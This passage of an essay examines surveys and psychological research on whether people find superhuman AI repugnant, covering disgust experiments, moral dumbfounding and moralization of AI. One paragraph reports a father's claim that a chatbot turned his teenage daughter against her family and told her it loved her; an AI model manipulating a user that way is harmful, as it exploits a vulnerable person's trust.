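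But only 39.7% of them thought that AI would let us control nature in ways that humans shouldn't, which is the familiar complaint about playing God. More of them, 64.4%, thought that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. This suggests that many people were thinking of the boundary between humans and machines, which is also Boyd's main concern and has little to do with how clever the machine is.

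The 26.5% who thought it wrong to create AI are the most likely to have a principled objection, but the figure is hard to interpret. Respondents had to disregard the benefits, but the statement didn't mention the harms. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe could reasonably agree that no benefit would justify creating it, then drop the objection on learning that it was safe. Fewer respondents (24.2%) agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, so a few of those who called it wrong must have meant something like "a bad idea".

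The survey was also about AI in general. Before answering, respondents read a description that gave self-driving cars, photo applications that recognize faces, and applications that recommend music as examples. A person who is content with these everyday uses might be horrified by a mind that surpasses every human being, in which case the survey understates the objection to superhuman AI. Some who objected may have been thinking of their jobs, and might not object to a superhuman AI that left them employed. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, in which objectors were also a minority, has the same limitation.

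### Which feelings people report

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in early April how they felt about advances in AI, and let them choose any number of words from a list. Most often they chose "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Fewer chose "curious" (31%), "hopeful" and "scared" (both 23%), "impressed" (21%) or "excited" (16%). If we take these answers at face value, the typical American is wary of AI and somewhat interested in it, much as the participants in May's study were anxious and curious about cloning.

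But the list didn't include disgust, repugnance or even anger, and YouGov's respondents couldn't answer in their own words. Only 2% chose "none of the above", but someone who found AI revolting would probably have ticked "concerned" instead. Nearly three times as many of May's participants reported disgust when they saw the word as when they had to think of it themselves, so the method makes a large difference.

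Some evidence suggests that lists like this one miss stronger feelings. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, collected comments about AI in people's own words. It didn't systematically count every comment, but it found dozens of negative ones and very few positive ones, and concluded that many Americans hate AI "with a visceral passion" that multiple-choice answers may not capture. One father wrote that ChatGPT had turned his teenage daughter against her family and told her "I love you", and that he hated everything about AI.

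This father's reaction goes beyond concern. It may well be repugnance in the broad sense, since he recoils strongly from what the chatbot did and plainly thinks it was wrong. But he is reacting to what he believes an existing product did to his child, and a human stranger who did the same would have appalled him too. People who write comments also tend to have the strongest feelings, so dozens of angry comments can't show how common the anger is.

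Other polls count how many people are worried without showing how strongly they feel. A September Quinnipiac University poll found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It is reasonable to infer that voters who think extinction is likely but don't prioritize AI feel little fear, because someone who seriously expected to die would surely care how politicians dealt with it. The poll is weaker evidence that they feel little repugnance. Nearly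 everyone finds cannibalism repugnant, but nobody names it as a top political issue, because no one is proposing to legalize it. Companies are trying to build superhuman AI, so the comparison isn't exact, but many voters may not believe that they will succeed.

People also judge AI partly by what it is for. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a good effect on the country over the next ten years, but 57% expected it to have a good effect on medical research. Most people seem to be weighing what AI will do in each part of life, which is not how people usually think about things that revolt them, though someone could find AI repugnant and still believe it will cure diseases.

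### Do people mind a machine being cleverer?

Experiments suggest that people think better of a machine in at least one way when it is more intelligent. If superiority itself repelled them, we might expect them to think worse of it. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) report nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. Participants inferred from a machine's intelligence that it was more capable of moral judgement and more motivated to act morally.

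Myers and Everett regard this as a mistake. They appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very intelligent machine could have terrible ones. If they are right, some people fear superhuman AI less than they should, because they assume that a mind clever enough to outwit us would be too good to want to. This counts against the idea that any recoil from such a mind must be exaggerated fear.

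The experiments don't show that people would welcome a superior mind. Participants judged a machine's character, and a person can think a rival entirely honest and still hate losing to him. Participants may also have started with a low opinion of machines, so even if intelligence improves a machine's moral reputation, that reputation may still be bad. In the YouGov survey, 64% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and 56% expected it to be worse than people at complex ethical decisions even in ten years.

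People seem to mind a machine having authority over them more than a machine outperforming humans. In its March poll, Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven to be more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 14% would then want to rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both the tool and a human. But 80% would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and schedule. Part of the reason may be practical, since a program might be a harsh or stupid boss. Quinnipiac told people to assume that the medical tool was accurate but not that the supervisor was fair, so the gap might be smaller if people were told to assume both.

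This is relevant to superhuman AI because such an AI might end up in charge. A person who objects to that might object even if the machine were benevolent, and their objection would then not depend on danger. But it would be an objection to giving the machine power, so it would not apply to a superhuman AI that only answered questions in mathematics.

### A survey of disgust at superhuman AI

None of these surveys measured disgust at superhuman AI. A survey that did would have to make sure people were picturing AI that is actually superhuman. Future of Life Institute reported that 49% of Americans in 2025 expected companies to develop superhuman AI within five years. Six months later, only 28% of Americans surveyed by YouGov expected AI to be better than professionals at scientific research in ten years. An AI that can't beat professional scientists at research isn't superhuman, so evidently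 many people expect superhuman AI without expecting the abilities it would have. When they say whether superhuman AI horrifies them, they may be picturing something like the chatbot on their phone.

A better survey could borrow May's method and add to it. Researchers would take each respondent through these steps:

1. Read a description of an AI that far exceeds the best human scientists, strategists and philosophers, with no mention of benefits or risks.
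2. Write down, before seeing any list, whatever feelings come to mind.
3. Choose feelings from a list that includes disgust, fear, anger, sadness, curiosity and wonder, and rate how strong each one is.
4. Say whether it would be wrong to create this AI, and what about it would make it wrong.
5. Suppose that the AI is safe and does a great deal of good, and answer the questions about feelings and wrongness again.
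6. Say honestly whether they managed to suppose this.

The last step is there because people may agree to suppose the AI is safe without believing it. Researchers should report the answers of people who accepted the supposition separately from the answers of those who didn't.

To find out what disgusts people, the researchers would also need to vary the description. Half the respondents could read about a superhuman AI and half about one with ordinary human abilities. Within each group, half would read that the AI has feelings and half that it has none. If the ordinary AI disgusts just as many people, they are not reacting to superiority. If many more people are disgusted when the AI has feelings, they may be objecting to the creation of an artificial person, perhaps because somebody would own it. With 2,000 respondents, each comparison would have 1,000 people on each side. The margin of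 error on the difference would be about four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point difference with confidence, but not a difference of two or three points.

Respondents should also rate something plainly wrong but not physically revolting, such as a banker who cheats pensioners. Some people will say that the banker disgusts them. If they say this as often about the banker as about superhuman AI, their answers about AI may express only strong disapproval. Also asking about Hoel's half-human, half-chimpanzee creature would show whether people react to superhuman minds in the way he thinks they should.

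To support Kass's view, the survey would need to find that people often named disgust before seeing the list, that undecided people felt it too, and that it persisted among those who really supposed the machine was safe. If most people instead wrote "scared" and calmed down once they imagined a safe machine, the survey would have found widespread fear but very little repugnance.

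## Whether the reaction comes before the judgement and yields to reasons

A survey might find that many people are repelled by superhuman AI even when they imagine that it is safe. If their repugnance merely followed from their opinion that building such an AI is wrong, it would not be separate evidence for that opinion. Giubilini gave the same warning about disgust at cloning.

Kass's argument therefore requires that people feel repugnance before they reach a verdict, or at least independently of it. Coming first wouldn't make the feeling trustworthy, because its cause might have nothing to do with right and wrong. Psychologists have tested whether such feelings affect moral judgement by exposing people to something disgusting, such as a bad smell, and then asking them to judge something unrelated, such as theft. A positive result would support Kass by showing that a feeling can lead people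 to a moral judgement, but it would also show that the feeling can mislead them, since the smell has no bearing on how wrong theft is.

### Bad smells and bitter drinks

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) traces these experiments to 2005, when the psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read about wrongs and judged the same behaviour more immoral when the description contained their word.

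In one experiment in *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues released a novelty "fart spray". People who smelled it rated a range of offences as more immoral than people who had smelled nothing. In other experiments, participants worked in a filthy room, wrote about a physically disgusting experience, or watched the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. These methods also made judgements harsher, but only among people who habitually attend to the state of their own bodies.

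Later attempts to repeat such results often failed. Schnall and two other colleagues had found that people who washed their hands after watching the film judged less harshly than people who didn't. Another team ran the same experiment with enough participants to have a 99% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and found no difference. Schnall's own group also found no change in judgements when participants plunged their arms into a gooey substance. The group suggested that people allowed for their disgust because the goo was so obviously its source. That may be right, but if disgust can fail to affect judgement because it is either too weak or too strong, hardly any result could count against the theory.

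Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, about twenty of them unpublished. On average, disgusted participants judged more harshly by 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would be harsher than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03, effectively nothing, in the unpublished ones. After correcting the published results for journals' preference for positive findings, Landy and Goodwin estimated the effect at −0.01.

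Large new experiments support the lower figure. In *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) combined eleven replications of an experiment in which people who drank something bitter had judged more harshly. Across more than 1,100 participants, the bitter drink did not have that effect. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, by Donnellan, Ebersole, Narr and others, reports two studies with 1,412 participants in which disgust did not directly make judgements more severe, even among people sensitive to their bodily states.

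A newer review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It put the average effect of disgust on moral judgement at 0.40, but many of the studies it included only compared people who are easily disgusted with people who are not. In the 61 studies of disgust that people felt at the time, the effect was 0.30, so a disgusted participant would judge more harshly than one who was not disgusted about 58% of the time. The effect also varied by method, from 0.41 with tastes, smells and other sensory stimuli to 0.05 with dirty surroundings and zero with cleaning tasks.

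The two reviews disagree partly because Salvo and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed work, and Landy and Goodwin had found hardly any effect in work that wasn't peer-reviewed. Salvo and colleagues saw no clear sign of publication bias in their data, but nobody can fully correct for unpublished experiments. The large replications are more convincing than either review's average, and they suggest the effect is very small if it exists.

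Even where researchers find that disgusted people judge more harshly, disgust may not be the cause. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The people with a hand in ice water were the harshest, perhaps because any discomfort makes people less forgiving.

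These results weaken one of the sceptic's explanations. If a disgusting smell barely changes what people think of theft, it is less likely that people condemn a technology only because something about it disgusted them. But the results do little to support Kass, because they also remove what had looked like the best evidence that feelings lead moral judgement.

He could fairly object that the experiments test the wrong feeling. Someone who recoils from incest is reacting to the act being judged, while someone in a smelly room is reacting to the smell, which a sensible person would set aside before judging anybody. The experiments show that people mostly manage to do this, but they can't show whether people rely on repugnance that the act itself provokes.

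### Disgust at wrongdoing

There is better evidence that wrongdoing provokes disgust. Salvo and colleagues found an average effect of 0.55 across 78 studies with 10,617 participants. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment in which people who had read about a moral violation were more likely to complete the fragment "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". They were also more likely to choose a cleaning product when the researchers offered them a gift.

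The participants in these studies read about a wrong and then reported a feeling, but they could have felt disgusted before they reached a verdict. The studies therefore don't show that the verdict produced the disgust, which a critic of Kass needs to be true.

It is also unclear whether people who report disgust are feeling disgust. Landy and Goodwin note that in everyday speech people often use the word to express anger. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* describes two small studies in which anger was more closely associated with immorality than disgust was. Participants in the second study attributed disgust largely to events that might expose someone to disease, including morally good ones, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. When the researchers separated immorality from exposure to disease, most of the association between immorality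 and disgust disappeared.

The link between wrongdoing and disgust also varies between countries. Salvo and colleagues found an effect of 0.62 in the United States, but only 0.19 in the studies from China, India, Turkey and other Asian countries, which is too small to distinguish from zero given the number of participants. If disgust were a way of perceiving wrongs, we would expect the link to be about equally strong everywhere. Kass might say that some cultures perceive wrongs better than others, which is possible, but he would need a reason to think that his own is one of them.

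### Holding on to a verdict

Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. He wrote that "one feels a quick flash of revulsion" at the thought of incest and knows that something is wrong. His best-known evidence is "moral dumbfounding", in which people keep a verdict after losing every reason they gave for it.

Haidt and two colleagues described the effect in 2000 in an unpublished paper, *Moral Dumbfounding*. They told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling. The pair use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students objected that a child might have birth defects, the interviewer mentioned the contraception, and when they said the pair would be hurt, the interviewer pointed out that they weren't. Many students gave up their reasons one after another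 and still said the sex was wrong.

These students fit Kass's view that a person can be right about incest without having an argument. A sceptic can cite them too. If people keep a verdict whatever happens to their reasons, the reasons weren't supporting it, and we can't learn much from what they say about whether the verdict is true.

The psychologist Edward Royzman doubts that the students lacked reasons. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), he and two colleagues asked people whether they believed the story's assurances that nothing bad would come of the incest. Many did not. Others thought incest was wrong in principle, which is a reason even if the interviewer wouldn't accept it. After setting both groups aside, the researchers found hardly anyone who condemned the pair for no reason.

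An earlier study by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman tested the role of disgust more directly. As Landy and Goodwin describe it, participants read about someone who could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. If the stronger feeling decides the matter, people more disgusted by the incest than sorry for the victim should have told the person to refuse. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their answers better than the strength of either feeling. Royzman found something similar with a dinner guest who spits into a napkin. Participants' beliefs about whether the guest had harmed or upset anyone predicted their verdicts better than their disgust did.

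This is good evidence that people who condemn a taboo act are often thinking about harm, but it doesn't quite show that the thought of harm came first. Roache and Clarke pointed out that people tend to think an outcome more likely when it horrifies them, so a reader who recoils from Julie and Mark may doubt the happy ending because of the recoil. With superhuman AI, however, it is reasonable to doubt a happy ending whether or not a person feels repugnance, since nobody knows how to guarantee its safety.

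### Genetically modified food

Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin looked for this kind of unyielding judgement in people's attitudes to genetically modified food. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), they reported that 64% of the Americans they surveyed opposed it. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks. These "absolute" opponents made up 45% of the whole sample, and they were more disgusted than the other participants when they imagined people eating genetically modified food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers controlled for how risky and how beneficial people thought the food was.

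Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argued in reply, in *No Absolutism Here* (2016), that perceived harm predicted moral judgement about thirty times better than disgust did. Royzman and three colleagues argued in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020) that concern about consequences explained most of the opposition and that the original question had made opponents look more absolutist than they were.

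The critics have a good point about the question, since people may agree to a ban "no matter how small the risks" to express that they think the risks are large. Similarly, a man who says he wouldn't eat at a certain restaurant for a million pounds is expressing how much he dislikes it, and we don't expect him to turn down the money. But probably not all of the absolute opponents meant their answer this way. Some people do think that certain things should never be done, and they have no other answer to choose.

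Food is also where disgust is most likely to play a role, because people eat it. If researchers disagree about whether disgust drives opposition to genetically modified food, there is less reason to expect it to drive opposition to artificial minds.

### Moral opposition to AI

Inbar later did similar research on AI with Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and others. The latest version of their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, contains four studies. In the first, they measured the moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained slightly more of it than headlines about genetically modified organisms or vaccines. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Journalists write headlines to attract readers, so these results reflect how the press presented AI more than how the public felt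 about it.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications, and between 6% and 44% opposed each one. Most opponents said that no benefit would change their minds. Most also said that a small amount was as bad as a large amount, and that the application was wrong everywhere and for everyone. If more than half of each application's opponents gave such answers, absolute opponents made up at least 3% of Americans for the least opposed application and at least 22% for the most opposed.

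People who opposed one application tended to oppose the others, so the researchers could summarize each person's answers with a single score. They took this score to measure a general moral feeling about AI rather than separate estimates of what each application would do. In an earlier version with only two studies, they inferred from the same pattern that "initial moral intuitions guide later reasoning".

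The pattern is consistent with that inference but doesn't establish it, because a general reason would produce the same pattern as a general feeling. An illustrator who thinks that AI companies took people's work without paying would object to AI art, chatbots and legal tools alike, because the companies built them all the same way. So would someone who distrusts the companies' owners. To find out whether the feeling came first, researchers would have to study people before they had formed a view, which is difficult with a technology that has been in the news every day for four years.

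In the last study, the researchers invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and others after 573, and gave them a task in which using AI would have been to their advantage. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. They gave up some of that advantage for the sake of their view, which makes it hard to dismiss their survey answers as careless.

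But this study, too, leaves open whether the feeling or the judgement came first. It shows that people held the conviction well before the researchers measured the behaviour. They may have reached it through repugnance, argument or listening to their friends, and may have been avoiding AI long before the first survey.

The researchers also found that people who moralized AI mostly defended their opposition in practical terms. Inzlicht gives the example of a colleague who refuses to use AI and complains that it wastes water. Once you answer that, he complains that it makes things up, and when you tell him it has become much more accurate, he says the struggle of doing the work was the point all along. Inzlicht concludes that the colleague is rationalizing a gut feeling.

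He may be, but nobody has refuted his last reason, unlike the first two, and it is close to Boyd's argument that spending years on a problem makes a scientist patient and careful. A person can start with the objections he expects others to accept and mention the one he cares about only when those fail. He would then have had a reason from the beginning but argued for it badly.

None of the applications in this research was a superhuman AI, so the results can't show how many people would oppose one on principle.

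### How much unnaturalness matters

Among the qualities people object to in AI, unnaturalness seems closest to what Kass had in mind. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, measured its importance alongside that of four other qualities. They listed 100 things that people or organizations might do with AI or to it, and analysed the answers of 589 Americans. Each participant saw twelve of the 100, ticked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

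The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between the items on the list. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%, so people were not just weighing risk against benefit. The table shows how many points acceptability would change if everyone, instead of nobody, ticked a quality while the other four stayed the same.

| Kind of item | Unnaturalness | Dishonesty | Risk | Reduced accountability | Benefit |
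|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal uses | −1.59 | −1.16 | −1.04 | −0.11 | +2.72 |
| Organizational uses | −2.62 | −2.27 | −1.64 | −0.99 | +1.05 |
| Treatment of AI | −2.74 | −2.73 | −2.01 | −0.81 | +0.26 |

Unnaturalness counted against an item more than risk did in every row. For example, 97% of respondents called a romantic relationship with a robot unnatural, 42% called it risky, 26% called it dishonest, 12% said it reduced accountability, and 11% saw a benefit. With these figures, the formula for personal uses gives an acceptability of about 1.9, and the actual average was 1.89. If nobody had called the relationship unnatural, the formula would have given about 3.4, which is still mildly unacceptable.

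People also rated merging a pet with AI to make the pet cleverer as slightly less acceptable (1.77) than letting AI pass criminal sentences without human review (1.85). Far more saw a risk in the sentencing (91%) than in the enhanced pet (63%), but 87% called the pet unnatural. Hoel wanted people to treat AI like a human-animal hybrid, and the pet comes closer to one than anything else on the list.

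As in the experiments on disgust, the judgement may have come first. Participants ticked the qualities before rating the same items for acceptability, but someone who already disapproved of robot romance may have ticked "unnatural" to express that disapproval. To guard against this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the descriptions ticked by people who found an item acceptable and people who found it unacceptable. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, about half as much as before. The two groups also agreed fairly well about which items were unnatural. So the word means more to people than "I disapprove", though disapproval probably explains part of the original result.

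People can also call something unnatural without recoiling from it. Although 46% of participants thought it unnatural to apologize to an AI after giving it confusing instructions, this was among the most acceptable items, with an average rating of 5.25. People seem to use the word for anything odd, and oddness alone doesn't trouble them much when the act is harmless.

Participants with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable. The correlation was a modest 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical correlation between having experience of a particular use and accepting it was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organizational ones. People with experience saw more benefit in a use and were less likely to call it unnatural.

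This fits the view that unease is a response to novelty, but the acceptance may have come before the experience, because people who think robot romance is wrong don't try it. Such self-selection should matter less for organizational uses, since customers rarely choose whether a company answers them with a machine, and the relationship was indeed weaker there. Only an experiment that assigned the experience at random, or a study that followed people over time, could show how much experience increases acceptance.

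Learning how an AI works can have the opposite effect from using it. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that people find AI art less morally acceptable once they understand how it is made. When the auction house Christie's sold a collection of AI art in early 2025, more than 6,000 artists protested that companies had trained the models on copyrighted images without permission. Someone who admired the pictures and objected only after learning this would be responding to a new fact, rather than failing to get used to AI.

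None of the 100 items concerned creating a superhuman AI. The closest to the slavery objection was a workplace that treats an AI with human-like intelligence as property, to buy, sell or discard at will. It scored 3.65, just on the unacceptable side of neutral, and 52% saw a benefit in it. People found it quite acceptable for an organization to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24), but they strongly objected to a company deceiving an AI about its intended use (2.44). In the version published the following year, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) suggest that people are judging the human action, and see deception and coercion as bad ways to behave but switching off a machine as a legitimate exercise of control. If that is right, most people don't yet think of an AI as a victim, and anyone making the slavery objection will have to persuade them that it could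 be one.

### Whether a moral view should yield to evidence

Inzlicht thinks people should moralize as little as possible, and that when they do, their views should respond to evidence about good and harm. He distrusts opposition to AI that stays the same whatever AI turns out to do. In what appears to be his reply to a reader, he compares it to the belief, common in many countries, that homosexuality is an abomination. People who believe this don't claim that gay couples harm anybody, so evidence that gay couples are harmless can't correct the mistake.

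A defender of absolute opposition can answer that our opposition to slavery should be just as stubborn. An abolitionist who would change his mind on learning that slavery doubled the cotton harvest has misunderstood what is wrong with slavery. We don't think an abolitionist is closed-minded if he refuses to look at the harvest figures.

People can condemn both homosexuality and slavery regardless of the consequences, and they are badly wrong about homosexuality and right about slavery. So if somebody opposes AI regardless of the consequences, we learn almost nothing from that about whether they are right. The researchers are right to call such opposition moral, but that doesn't show whether it is reasonable.

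Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that opposition based on duty rather than results could be reasonable in principle. She then asks whether such opposition is reasonable for AI, given what we know about the technology and about how moralization works. According to Inzlicht's introduction, her analysis criticizes him too.

They disagree with AI's opponents partly about what AI is. Inzlicht introduced an earlier essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), by calling AI "normal technology" despite the hype and doom. Absolute opposition to a normal technology such as the dishwasher does seem strange, but people who object to superhuman minds deny that such a mind would be normal technology. The evidence that people can learn to live with chatbots doesn't settle whether they are right.

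Oldemburgo de Mello complains mainly that the fiercest critics abandon discussion, but she doesn't want them to stop moralizing. In what seems to be her own reply to a reader, she points out that people with extreme political views are often the best informed, and that AI companies have far more money and power than their moral critics. She asks critics to get their facts right, because companies and politicians can easily ignore an objection that contains a mistake.

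Facts can change the mind even of someone who doesn't care about consequences. An abolitionist who sees a man in chains will drop his objection if he learns that the man is an actor in a film, because he objects to treating people as property and nobody is doing that. Researchers who ask only whether good results would change an opponent's mind can't tell the abolitionist from someone who would object no matter what he learned.

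They could instead ask opponents of superhuman AI which facts about the machine would matter to them. Someone who objects to owning a person should drop that objection if the machine clearly has no inner life. Someone who objects to people losing control of their own affairs should care whether the machine makes decisions for them or only answers questions.
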